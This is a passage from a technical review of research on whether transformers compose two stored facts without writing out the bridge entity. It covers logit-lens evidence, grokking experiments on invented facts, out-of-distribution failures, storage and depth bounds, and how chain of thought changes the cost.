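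Their explanation is based on what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the model processes (John Lennon, spouse), the lower layers already retrieve Yoko Ono, and the upper layers only have to convert her vector into her name. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to combine Lennon's vector from one position with "spouse" at the next and retrieve the answer themselves. They learn to do this only for facts that served as second hops in training. For any other fact, they learn only to convert an entity vector into an output, not to use it as a query.

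Zhang and colleagues tested this by predicting the final vector from the layer 5 vector with a linear map. For single facts the prediction was almost perfect, so the upper layers did little beyond a simple conversion. For two-hop questions the prediction was much less accurate. They then trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, presenting each entity and relation as a pair of hidden vectors instead of tokens. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially, although this training included no two-hop questions.

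This repair confirms that the upper layers were the problem. They may have been unable to use a bridge as a query, or they may not have stored the facts they needed. The extra training supplied both the skill and the facts, so the repair doesn't show which was missing. The second possibility is close to Biran and colleagues' explanation, in which the second fact is stored below the layer where the bridge appears.

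Pretrained models sometimes make the kind of error that Zhang and colleagues' account predicts. According to Pan and colleagues, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou found in 2025 that models often fail because features in high layers promote the bridge so strongly that it outscores the answer. This would explain why a model answers "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Biran and colleagues' results are also consistent with this. Using Patchscopes, they decoded the right answer at the end of the prompt for 33 to 65% of the questions that the models got wrong. The models may have retrieved the answer and then favoured something else, though the decoding run may also have helped produce the answer.

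In one respect, the small models behave more like a pure lookup table than pretrained models do. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge entity's vector in layer 5 with the first layer's vector for the same entity as input. Their cosine similarity (the overlap after scaling both vectors to length 1) was −0.003, about what unrelated key and value codes would give. Sending such a vector back to the lower layers should have no effect, but in pretrained models, sending late vectors back repaired a third or more of the failures. At least some of those vectors therefore seem to work as queries without a separate converter.

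### Visible bridges that may do nothing

Khandelwal and Pavlick compared questions with and without a visible bridge in Llama 3 3B. Their prompts gave ten examples of inputs and outputs, such as films paired with years, and usually didn't name the relations, because naming them might encourage the model to work step by step. They measured the strength of the bridge by the reciprocal of the best rank its first token reached under the logit lens, so first place scores 1 and tenth place 0.1. In 82% of the correctly answered questions, the score was either at least 0.5 or below 0.1, so the model tended to form a clear bridge or hardly any.

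A visible bridge was a poor predictor of a correct answer. Across tasks, its strength explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy. Averaged over all questions, the bridge was clearer when the model was right, but this was probably because the right and wrong answers came from different mixes of tasks. Within many tasks, it was also clearly visible when the model was wrong. Biran and colleagues similarly found a bridge in 41 to 78% of failures and 46 to 75% of successes.

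Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether visible bridges affect a model's answer by patching vectors between tasks that share a first step, such as giving the Spanish for a word's opposite and giving the German for it. Suppose the model is working on the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus", and the researchers insert a vector from the German task with "philosophical", whose opposite they give as "practical". If the vector carries the bridge, "práctico" should become more likely, even though it is the answer to neither original question. On average, answers of this kind did become more likely, so the bridge does affect the answer in these tasks. But the German answer, "praktisch", became more likely too, so the vector also carried the other task or its answer.

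The effects were smaller when the task was to name the headquarters or chief executive of the company behind a product. In an arithmetic task, the model had to add 100 and then double the result. Inserting a vector from a task that added 10 mainly made that task's final answer more likely. The bridge was readable in the inserted vector, but the vector may have influenced the output only through the final answer.

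Pretrained models can therefore use an unwritten bridge as a query. The evidence is good for US states, for the countries in Shi's experiment, and for opposites that the model then translates. For most other facts, the only evidence is that the bridge can be decoded. A bridge is most likely to be unused when it can be decoded only in the last layers, or when the model forms it equally well on questions it gets wrong.

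Right answers without a visible bridge, as with the birth years of film directors, are harder to interpret. The logit lens may miss some bridges, but a second decoding method gave broadly similar results across the tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that visible bridges were rarer in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding gave a result close to the answer's output vector (r² = 0.65). This suggests that the model sometimes goes directly from the input to the answer. For instance, a film's embedding might reflect when the film was made, which would narrow down when its director was born.

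## Can long training teach a small transformer to compose facts?

A small transformer can learn to compose stored facts if it trains long enough, but usually only if those facts also appeared in other compositions during training. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, where they trained models from scratch on invented facts so that they knew exactly what each model had seen.

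### Forty thousand facts and a very long run

Wang and colleagues created 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each represented by one token. They gave each entity 20 of the relations at random and linked each of these to another random entity, which made 40,000 atomic facts (single triples). An atomic fact has the form (h, r₁) → b, and a two-hop question has the form (h, r₁, r₂) → t, where h is the head entity, b the bridge and t the answer. In this notation, the Imagine question would be the three tokens Imagine, performer and spouse. The model had the same design as GPT-2, with eight layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

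The researchers then split the facts into two groups. The in-distribution (ID) facts, 95% of the total, appeared in training both singly and in two-hop examples. The remaining 5%, the out-of-distribution (OOD) facts, appeared only singly. An ID question combines two ID facts that were not combined in training, and an OOD question combines two OOD facts. The training data therefore included every fact needed for either kind of question.

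The 38,000 ID facts can form about 722,000 two-hop questions. The training data in the main run included 273,600 of them, or 7.2 for every ID fact, and this ratio of composed to atomic facts mattered a great deal.

After about 14,000 training steps, or 23 passes through the data, the model got more than 99% of the training examples right. Its accuracy on new ID questions had never exceeded 9.2% up to then, so it had mostly memorised the training data. Training would normally stop there, but Wang and colleagues continued for about 50 times as many steps, or more than 1,000 passes, and ID accuracy slowly climbed to nearly 100%. This late generalisation is called grokking, and Alethea Power and colleagues first described it in 2022 for small algorithmic tasks. Accuracy on OOD questions was still zero after 2 million steps.

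Larger models learned in fewer steps but showed the same pattern. Models whose entities had two-token names, like a first and last name, also showed it, although ID generalisation came later when many entities shared name tokens.

### A second copy of the facts

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to study how one such model, trained at a ratio of 9, produces its answers. For the patching, they used vectors from runs in which they had changed one input token. They found a circuit, a set of vectors and connections that together carry out the computation.

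The lower layers look up (h, r₁) and leave the bridge at the position of r₁ in layer 5. At the next position, they only pass r₂ upward. The layers above combine the bridge with r₂ and look up the answer. Since these layers can't use the facts stored in the lower layers, they need their own copy of the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues' hand-built network has the same design, with the full table in every layer.

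The copy also explains the failure on OOD questions. Training pushes the upper layers to store a fact only if some composed example uses it as a second hop, and no example uses the OOD facts that way. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the model still finds the right bridge in OOD questions. The upper layers have no entry for the fact that comes next. A lookup-table memory with a second, incomplete table would therefore produce both the success and the failure. Zhang and colleagues also locate the problem in the upper layers, but they attribute it to the way those layers learned to convert vectors into outputs instead of looking things up.

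The bridge was already readable in layer 5 when the model had only memorised its training data, as expected, since the atomic fact (h, r₁) → b requires the model to produce b at that position. But at that stage the bridge vector had little influence on the answer to a two-hop question, probably because the model was using memorised links from all three tokens to the answer. The bridge's influence grew over the long training after the model had fitted the data, as the upper layers learned the second lookup.

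### Why memorisation gives way

Wang and colleagues explain the late change by comparing how much each solution has to store. Pure memorisation needs one item for each atomic fact and one for each composed example:

40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600

The circuit stores the atomic facts once in the lower layers and at most once more in the upper layers, so it needs no more than 80,000 items. (The exact maximum is 78,000, because the 2,000 OOD facts never enter the upper copy.) Every further composed example adds an item to the memorised solution but nothing to the circuit, once the upper copy is complete:

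| Composed examples per ID fact | Items under pure memorisation | Items in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 245,200 | at most 78,000 |
| 7.2 | 313,600 | at most 78,000 |
| 18 | 724,000 | at most 78,000 |

The model has enough capacity either to memorise the answers or to learn a circuit that composes facts. Its layers contain about 57 million weights, while 313,600 answers chosen from 2,000 entities amount to only about 3.4 million bits. Training included weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and so favours solutions that fit the data with smaller weights, even when the model has capacity to spare. Gradient descent may have a similar bias. If the circuit fits the data with smaller weights than memorisation does, it should gradually replace memorisation, and sooner when the difference is larger.

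The experiments fit this account. Generalisation came faster with a higher ratio and with stronger weight decay. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on ID questions before it had finished fitting the training data, so generalisation was hardly delayed. That is an extreme case, however, because the training data then contained about 95% of all possible ID compositions.

If this account is right, the amount of data alone also shouldn't matter, because doubling the number of entities doubles both totals and leaves their ratio unchanged. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of entities at a fixed ratio of 9, the delay, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same. They concluded that grokking depends on the make-up of the data, whereas earlier work had proposed that it depends on a critical amount of data.

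Counting items gives only a rough estimate of how much weight a solution needs, though, and a higher ratio may help for another reason. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the evidence that two first hops are interchangeable. For example, "the performer of Imagine" and "the author of In His Own Write" both lead to Lennon. A model trained on examples where both phrases lead to the same spouse and birthplace could infer that they also lead to the same mother.

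Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on two-hop questions over 50 tokens, without showing them any single facts. The models learned a new question sooner when the training data contained more such shared evidence for it. Accuracy on questions without any such evidence stayed at chance, one in 50. In Wang and colleagues' data, two first hops with the same bridge share fewer than three second relations on average at a ratio of 7.2, but about 17 at a ratio of 18. A higher ratio therefore provides more evidence and also favours a more economical solution, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

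Chang and colleagues also found that the number of examples needed grows faster than the square of the number of tokens, with an exponent of 2.26. In their task any token can follow any bridge, so a larger vocabulary spreads the evidence more thinly. Wang and colleagues' finding that size doesn't matter seems to conflict with this, but it probably depends on their choice to give every entity 20 facts, however many entities there were.

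### Looking up two facts side by side

If the missing second copy causes the OOD failure, the failure should not occur on a task that needs two facts but only one table. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities a value for each of 20 attributes, such as age, and asked the model to compare two entities. The answer was one of three labels, which for age were "younger", "contemporary" and "older". They again trained the model on all the single facts but kept 10% of them out of the training comparisons.

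The model again generalised only after very long training, but this time it also answered the OOD questions. By layer 5, it had retrieved the two values at the positions of the two entities, and the upper layers compared them. Both lookups start from names in the input, so they can use the same layers and the same table. The upper layers need only the order of the 20 possible values, not facts about the entities, and they can learn that order from ID comparisons.

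Both tasks require two stored facts, so the number of facts can't explain the difference. In composition, the second lookup can't start until the first is finished. Claude Opus 4.5, a deployed model, showed a similar contrast. It was good at adding two recalled numbers but poor at using the sum for another lookup.

In a harder version, Wang and colleagues removed the OOD entities' attribute values from training. The model saw only some comparisons between OOD and ID entities, and then had to compare OOD entities with one another. It got 99.3% right, where guessing would give 33.3%, and it had inferred most of the missing values. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the facts in their prompts, got at most 37.3%. Long training can therefore make a model combine many facts, provided that the answer doesn't require a chain of lookups.

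Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, found the same contrast with facts from Wikipedia. Their source, a question set called 2WikiMultiHopQA, has only about one composed fact for every two atomic ones. They used a language model to generate more facts and questions, raising the ratio to 8 for comparisons and 6.25 for compositions, and trained an eight-layer model from scratch:

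| | ID questions | OOD questions | OOD without the added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100% | 96% | 59% |
| Composition | 93% | 7% | 3% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 95 to 100% therefore applies to comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country. The datasets were also small, with 1,000 atomic facts for comparison and 800 for composition.

### The first hop transfers and the second does not

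Wang and colleagues' OOD questions used an OOD fact for both hops, so a score of zero doesn't show which hop failed. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with mixed questions as well. They trained for up to three weeks:

| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ID | ID | Learned after memorisation |
| OOD | ID | Learned later and more slowly |
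| ID | OOD | Never learned |
| OOD | OOD | Never learned |

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. A fact that the model has seen only on its own can therefore be the first step in a chain but not the last.

Ye and colleagues explain this by the order in which a transformer reads. A vector can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, so the model forms the same vector at r₁ whether the input is the atomic fact (h, r₁) or the question (h, r₁, r₂). Training on an atomic fact therefore also trains the first hop of every question that begins with it. It does not train the second hop in the same way, because the bridge is an input token in the first position of an atomic fact but a hidden vector in the second position of a two-hop question.

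In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed every training example that used certain ID facts as a second hop, but kept those facts as single facts and as first hops. The model then failed the questions that needed those facts as the second hop, and its other answers were unaffected. It also learned second hops earlier when they were more frequent in the composed examples. On three-hop questions, an OOD fact worked only as the first hop.

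Even the first hop transfers only under certain conditions. Transfer worked when 80% of the facts were ID but not when 50% or 30% were. It also failed when the researchers removed the ID facts' single statements from training. Ye and colleagues think that the many ID facts establish a standard vector for each bridge, and that the OOD facts gradually come to produce the same vector. They call the resulting success "illusory" because the model has not learned a general rule. But a chain of lookups needs this kind of agreement, with every route to an entity ending in the same vector.

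They measured that agreement directly. While the model was still memorising, the vectors that different facts produced for the same bridge were scattered. These vectors clustered together as ID accuracy rose, and the OOD facts' vectors joined them later, as the model began to answer the mixed questions correctly. The logit lens would not have revealed this change, because it could already decode the bridge from 92% of the ID vectors during memorisation.

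The lens can also miss a bridge that the model uses. In one variant, Ye and colleagues withheld the standalone statements of the ID facts but kept the composed examples. The model first learned to name the bridges of the withheld facts, then lost this ability as it improved on the two-hop questions. Its bridge vectors evidently didn't need to resemble the output code for a name. This may be why some pretrained models answer correctly without a visible bridge.

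Ye and colleagues also inserted bridge vectors into questions with a different second relation. This swap can show whether a vector encodes the bridge or the finished answer. It worked mainly in the middle layers at r₁, and almost never while the model was still memorising.

If second hops fail because single facts never appear in the right form, changing the form might help. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) added a second version of every atomic fact with a meaningless placeholder token in front, which moves the entity and relation to the positions that the bridge and the second relation occupy in a two-hop question. They added no new compositions and kept an ordinary eight-layer model.

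On a small graph with 200 entities and 20 relations, OOD accuracy then rose from near zero to 100%. It rose only partway when some of the OOD facts lacked a placeholder version. The model failed when only the OOD facts had one, so placeholder versions seem to help only if the model can connect them to facts it already composes. On Wang and colleagues' full graph of 2,000 entities, OOD accuracy improved but did not reach 100% before training stopped.

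An ordinary transformer can therefore achieve nonzero OOD accuracy, even without any examples that compose the OOD facts. It isn't clear how the new model succeeds, because Venuto and Venuto didn't examine its circuit. The upper layers may have stored the OOD facts in their own table, as intended, or the model may have learned a different solution. The method also relies on fixed token positions, which ordinary sentences don't have.

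### Is the late jump itself important?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, question whether grokking is worth the large amount of computation it takes, and whether a sudden rise in accuracy marks the moment when a model discovers a rule. Their transformers share weights between layers, so the second hop can use the same stored facts as the first, and the model can eventually answer OOD questions.

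The researchers' model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to form the right bridges for out-of-distribution (OOD) questions, but it answered them reliably only after a million steps. The researchers then trained another model with extra composed examples, which paired each OOD fact they tested with an in-distribution (ID) fact. This model answered reliably within 300,000 steps, and it also formed the right bridges before it could do so. The two models did equally well when the researchers later taught them new facts.

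He and colleagues conclude that the model uses ID facts to build its two-step path early, and that grokking is the slow process of fitting the remaining facts into this path. Long training would then substitute for composed examples and wouldn't make the model a better reasoner. This is convincing for the OOD facts in their models. But they used a ratio of 18, at which Wang and colleagues also saw hardly any delay on ID questions. In the model whose circuit Wang and colleagues traced, which had a ratio of 9, the path was not there from the start, because the second lookup for ID facts formed during the long delay.

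The study also found that accuracy can jump late in training without the expected circuit. When the extra examples used OOD facts only as second hops, accuracy on OOD questions still rose late, but the logit lens didn't show the right bridge in the middle layers. He and colleagues call this fake grokking. The lens result alone wouldn't justify that term, because Ye and colleagues' model used bridges it could no longer output. But He and colleagues' model also failed to compose new facts with old ones after further training, which suggests that it had learned something narrower.

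Chang and colleagues found another case of high accuracy without a unified bridge. In one of their tasks, the middle token affects the answer both directly and through the bridge. After 36,000 passes through nearly all the possible ID questions, a model answered 96% of the test questions correctly. Its vectors were grouped by the combination of bridge and middle token rather than by the bridge alone, so it had in effect learned a separate version of each bridge for each middle token.

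Even a model with the intended circuit doesn't always apply it to new facts. He and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 2,000 new atomic facts, 8,000 old ones, and the compositions of the old facts. The models could use a new fact as the first hop almost immediately. When the new fact was the second hop, they found the bridge entity but not the answer.

This failure may occur because the bridge vector doesn't match the key under which fine-tuning stored the new fact. That is more likely than a missing second copy, because these models reuse the same weights for both hops. If the mismatch is the cause, a shared table removes the need to store facts twice, but training still has to make the output of one lookup usable as the input to the next.

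### People who never appear in a composed sentence

All these models, apart from Abramov and colleagues', learned from strings of invented tokens. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* examines the same question using biographies in ordinary English. Its 100,000 fictional people each have six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus a friend and an enemy. The researchers divided the people into two halves and chose each person's friend and enemy from that person's own half. The training text for one half could include composed statements, while the other half had only plain biographies.

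A GPT-2 model trained without any composed statements recalled 97% of the single facts about the second half but answered two-hop questions no better than chance. Versions with up to 774 million parameters did no better. Training was again long, at about 650 passes through the biographies.

The researchers then tried nine ways of adding text about the first half. One only restated single facts as structured triples. The other eight included two-hop statements, written in English, as triples, or both. Some statements left out the bridge ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford") and others named it ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford").

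Formats that left out the bridge, used alone or with other formats, raised two-hop accuracy to between 54 and 76% for people in the first half, whose two-hop questions had not appeared in fine-tuning. When every format named the bridge, accuracy stayed at 2%. If a sentence names the bridge, "Delia Crane", the model can look up her birthplace directly from her name, so it gets no practice in using an unwritten bridge.

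For people in the second half, two-hop accuracy was 1 to 2% with all nine formats. Recall of single facts fell from 97% to between 40 and 82% with the formats that taught the first half's compositions, probably because the added text replaced plain biographies. But lost facts can't explain the failure, because the model answered none of the second half's two-hop questions for which it got both single facts right. In an even clearer case, a version with Llama's architecture trained on one of the formats recalled 99% of the second half's single facts and answered 77% of the first half's two-hop questions, but only 1% of the second half's.

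The model's success with the first half is less certain evidence of composition. The added text covered everyone in that half, so it may have stated the tested facts directly. The model could then have recalled that Marcus's friend was born in Ashford rather than combining two facts. The researchers suspect that it learned associations about particular people, not a reusable way to compose facts. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1 to 2% even for the first half.

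The experiment also doesn't show which hop fails for people in the second half. Their friends and enemies come from the same half, so every two-hop question about them joins two facts that appeared in training only on their own. Wang and colleagues' models never answered such questions correctly either. A test in which someone from the second half has a friend in the first would show whether the first hop also transfers in ordinary language.

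## How much storage, depth and training data does unwritten composition need?

If a transformer must store a second copy of its facts in its upper layers, as the circuits in grokked models suggest, it should need about twice as much storage for two-hop questions as for single facts. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose tested this by measuring how many bits of factual information models of different sizes could hold, without looking inside the networks.

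### Counting the copies of a fact

The test relies on a 2024 finding by Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that a transformer stores about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter if it is trained on each fact about 1,000 times. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the content of English Wikipedia and textbooks.

A fact that picks out one of 10,000 people takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits to store. To measure how many bits a model stores, the researchers add up the bits in all the facts and subtract the model's total loss, which is the number of bits still needed to specify every right answer. The result equals the total bits in the facts if the model gives every right answer a probability of 1, and zero if it gives every possible answer the same probability.

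For two-hop questions, the total depends on how the model finds its answers. Johnston and colleagues invented up to 250,000 people, each with 17 relations to other people, such as a mother and a boss, and four properties, such as a birth city. For 10,000 of these people, counting only the relations, the storage would be:

| How the model answers | Bits | Parameters, at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
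| One table of facts, used for both hops | 2.3 million | 1.1 million |
| Two tables, one for each hop | 4.5 million | 2.3 million |
| A memorised answer to every two-hop question | 38 million | 19 million |

They trained four-layer models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, typically for about 10 million steps, and converted each model's loss into bits under all three assumptions. Under the right assumption, the curve should approach 2 bits per parameter as the models fill up, but not exceed it. For direct answers, the two-table assumption fitted much better than either alternative. With a chain of thought, the models held more than they could have if every fact were stored twice, and came close to the limit for a single table.

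Johnston and colleagues don't consider this conclusive. Their models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter in the same test on single facts, and deeper, 12-layer models gave less consistent results. But the predictions for one and two tables differ by a factor of two, which is more than the uncertainty about the limit.

The models' mistakes also suggest two tables, one for each hop, because without a chain of thought the models could use a fact only at a hop where training had used it. With a chain of thought, they could always use a fact as the second hop, even if training had never used it there, but they still failed when the first person had never appeared in a two-hop example.

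These models did worse in one respect than those of Ye and colleagues, which eventually learned to use a singly trained fact as a first hop. This may be because Johnston and colleagues worked with models close to their storage limit, which have little room for anything that doesn't reduce the training loss.

### Small models that never stop memorising

A small model can fill up with memorised answers to two-hop questions before it learns any facts to compose. Johnston and colleagues found this when they cut the number of relations from 17 to 4 but kept training on ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question. With 4 relations, there are only four times as many distinct two-hop questions as single facts, so each two-hop question came up 2.5 times as often as each fact. With 17 relations, each two-hop question had come up less often than each fact.

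The models learned almost nothing about the single facts and answered none of the held-out two-hop questions. The amount of information they stored matched what would be expected if they had memorised every answer separately. Johnston and colleagues think that the models memorised the frequent two-hop answers first and continued until they reached capacity. To learn the single facts, they would then have had to forget some answers, which would have raised the loss before lowering it. Gradient descent tends not to take such a route, even though the models had enough capacity to do much better by composing facts. The grokked models had spare capacity, so they could build a circuit while still relying on memorisation.

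Looping could in principle remove the need for the second copy of the facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary models of 1 to 40 million parameters with models that run the same layers four times. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter, but the looped models did better on a test of manipulating knowledge.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) report a far lower figure in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*. They trained models on incomplete networks of facts and asked them to infer missing links, such as that a father's father is a grandfather. The smallest model that reached the best achievable performance had one parameter for every 0.008 bits. Unlike the bits in the recall figure, these measure how uncertain a walk through the network is, so the gap doesn't mean that reasoning takes 250 times as much storage as recall.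 The models also had to learn which relations combine to form others, whereas a two-hop question states both relations.

### Ten times the examples for each extra hop

Even a model with plenty of storage needs many composed examples in its training data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". They put 500 people into five groups of 100 and gave each person 20 relations, such as instructor or sponsor, to random people in the next group. Every question started with a person in the first group and moved to the next group with each hop. The training data included all the individual facts and some of the composed questions, and the test used the remaining questions.

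These are the smallest amounts of training data, among those they tried, that gave an accuracy above 80%:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

The model's accuracy rose abruptly, from 6.3% with 1 million four-hop training questions to 100% with 2 million. On a smaller dataset with 10 relations, the number of training questions needed grew from 4,000 to 20,000 to 80,000.

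Yao and colleagues conclude that the need for data grows exponentially with the number of hops. Three widely spaced points can't establish the exact form of the growth, and the two-hop requirement may be lower than 20,000, the smallest amount they tried. But the growth is clearly steep, even though these are all in-distribution questions.

With 20,000 training questions, the two-hop model scores 99.9% and the four-hop model 2%. Each fact appears about ten times at its hop in both cases, so too little practice with individual facts doesn't explain the gap. Yao and colleagues attribute it to the number of possible relation sequences, which is 400 for two hops and 160,000 for four. When they allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops of a four-hop question, 20,000 questions were enough, and the number needed rose quickly as they allowed more relations. This fits their explanation,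 but the restriction also makes the chain easier to shorten. If the first two relations never change, the model can memorise where they lead for each of the 100 starting people and skip a hop.

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a task that alternates between mappings stated in the prompt and mappings the model must learn. The proof uses the statistical query model, in which a learner sees only approximate averages over the data, as a stand-in for gradient descent. If such a learner trains only on full-length chains, either its number of examples or its computing time must grow exponentially with chain length. If it also trains on shorter chains, both can grow polynomially. This holds whether the shorter chains come first or all lengths are mixed together.

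Yao and colleagues trained a model on two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop questions. It learned the four-hop task perfectly with 100,000 four-hop examples instead of 2 million. Including the 132,000 easier questions, it needed about a ninth as much composed data. Mixing the same questions from the start helped only a little. The curriculum seems to work because the model builds the early lookups first and then adds the later ones to them. The model still needed more four-hop than three-hop examples, so the curriculum only slowed the growth in required data with each added hop.

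On the smaller dataset, larger models with the GPT-2 architecture, up to about 770 million parameters, needed as many examples as smaller ones, and starting from a pretrained GPT-2 didn't help either. In ordinary English, a model may also need many composed examples, because their benefit may not spread to people they leave out. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, it didn't spread even when composed examples made up 70% of the training mix.

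Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples well before a model has been trained on its first trillion tokens, so that its internal vectors develop to support reasoning while it is still acquiring knowledge. His evidence comes from reasoning over facts given in the prompt, so it isn't clear how much these examples would help a model combine stored facts.

### Why longer chains need more layers

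Yao and colleagues found that their four-hop model looks up one person after another in successively higher layers. They replaced the model's vectors with ones from questions that differed in only one person along the chain. Changing the first person retrieved had the most effect in layer 1, changing the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people in higher layers. The lookups all happened at the last position because the question names its starting person near the end.

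A model with fewer layers than lookups should therefore fail, and in a preliminary test on the smaller dataset it did:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Models needed one more layer for each extra hop to reach 90% accuracy. The simplest explanation is that each lookup needs a key produced by the previous one.

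Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Let k be the number of hops, p the number of bits per stored number, d the size of the vectors and H the number of attention heads. In the questions, the relations come before the person's name, so the vectors at the relations can't depend on the person. The last positions receive information about the relations only through attention, and each head in each layer can carry at most pd bits to a position. If the attention pattern is the same for every person, these bits must specify the chain's answer for every person. For a suitable pair of relations, chains of length k can produce at least 1.5ᵏ different mappings from people to answers, and telling them apart takes more than k/2 bits.

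The bound is far too weak to explain the table. For GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 12 heads, with 16-bit numbers, it requires a second layer only for chains of more than about 1.2 million hops. The proof also assumes that attention ignores the person's identity, and Yao and colleagues don't know whether it holds without this assumption. The evidence that depth grows linearly therefore comes from the experiments.

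A transformer sometimes needs fewer layers than hops. For the mixed task of Wang, Nichani and colleagues, log₂ k + 1 layers are enough for k hops, or four layers for eight hops. The prompt lists where each mapping sends every item, so the network can work on all parts of the chain at once. One layer joins neighbouring steps into pairs, the next joins pairs into fours, and so on. A question like "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" only names the relations, without listing where they send each item.

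A better-known impossibility result doesn't apply to stored facts. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) considers a prompt that lists everyone's mother and every mother's profession, then asks for the profession of John's mother. It proves that a single attention layer can't answer reliably if H(d + 1)p is less than n log n, where n is the number of people in each list. The list of professions contains n log n bits, but attention can carry only H(d + 1)p bits to the last position. Facts in the weights aren't subject to this limit, because the same weights are available at every position. Peng and colleagues point out that the argument also rules out a single lookup in a long enough list, so it isn't specific to composition. The argument breaks down with more than one layer. Chen, Peng and Wu extend this kind of argument to several layers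 in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), but again for functions that the prompt supplies.

### Paying in width or in embeddings

Ravfogel and colleagues study facts that the model has stored. Their setting has N entities and R relations, and each relation maps every entity to a different entity. They describe two networks that answer k-hop questions in a single forward pass through k layers.

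One design stores the full table of facts in every layer, so its MLPs need a width on the order of NR. The other writes the answers to all possible k-hop questions about an entity into that entity's embedding and stores no facts in its MLPs. The embedding of Imagine would contain the performer's spouse, the performer's mother, the composer's spouse and so on. Each layer uses the next relation to discard the answers that don't fit, until one is left. There are Rᵏ sequences of relations, and each answer takes about log N numbers, so the embedding needs on the order of Rᵏ log N numbers, and the MLPs need a similar width.

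With a chain of thought, one layer is enough for any number of hops. The embedding then only has to contain an entity's direct facts, which takes on the order of R log N + k numbers, and the MLP picks out the one the question asks for. For 4,096 entities and 16 relations, ignoring constant factors, the sizes are:

| Design | What must be large | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of facts in every layer | MLP width | 65,536 | 65,536 |
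| All answers in the embedding | Embedding and MLP width | 49,152 | 786,432 |
| Chain of thought | Embedding | 195 | 196 |

The embedding design needs more storage than the table at three hops, although it looks slightly smaller. Each of the 4,096 entities needs an embedding of that size, or about 200 million numbers in total before counting any MLP weights. In the table design, each hidden unit takes a vector of about 19 numbers as input, so 65,536 units have about 1.2 million input weights per layer.

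To find out whether a direct answer could be cheaper than this, Ravfogel and colleagues count the possible sets of facts. Each relation can arrange the N entities in N! ways, so there are (N!)ᴿ sets of facts. Some of them give the same answers to every k-hop question, but at most N! sets can share one list of answers. This leaves at least (N!)ᴿ⁻¹ different lists, and each requires a different network. A network with b bits in its weights and embeddings can take only 2ᵇ forms, so

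b ≥ (R − 1) log₂ N!

or about 649,000 bits in the example. If the embeddings are small, most of these bits must be in the attention and MLP weights.

This argument doesn't yet count against storing facts in the embeddings, because its total includes the bits in every embedding. But when a model answers directly, only the embeddings of the first entity and the relations enter the network. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore select entities whose k-hop neighbourhoods don't overlap. Each has Rᵏ answers that the other selected entities don't determine, and any information about those answers that doesn't fit in the entity's own embedding must be stored in the weights.

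The result leaves a gap for medium-sized embeddings. If an embedding has room for about Rᵃ answers, with a smaller than k, one would expect the weights to need on the order of N/Rᵃ bits, but the proof shows only that they need at least about N/Rᵏ. For 16 relations, four hops and an embedding with room for two hops, the proven minimum is 1/256 of the expected amount. Ravfogel and colleagues leave this case to future work.

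In the worked example, the bounds are weaker still. Embeddings of ten 16-bit numbers would hold enough bits to satisfy the first argument. The second applies to three-hop questions with 16 relations only when there are more than 33 million entities. The large numbers in the table are therefore what two known designs need, and another design might need less. The bounds are also on the number of weights rather than layers, so they don't show that a network must store its facts once per hop. A looped network could satisfy them with one copy.

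### What writing the name buys

Writing out a chain of thought lets the model use the bridge entity's own embedding. When it answers the Imagine question directly, the network receives the embedding of Imagine but never that of John Lennon, so any facts it uses about Lennon must come from its weights or from Imagine's embedding. Once the model has written "Lennon", the next pass looks up his embedding in the table. In the example with 4,096 entities, choosing which name to write takes 12 bits, and the table returns a vector of nearly 200 numbers that contains all of that entity's direct facts. The model needs to store those facts only once, however many chains pass through the entity.

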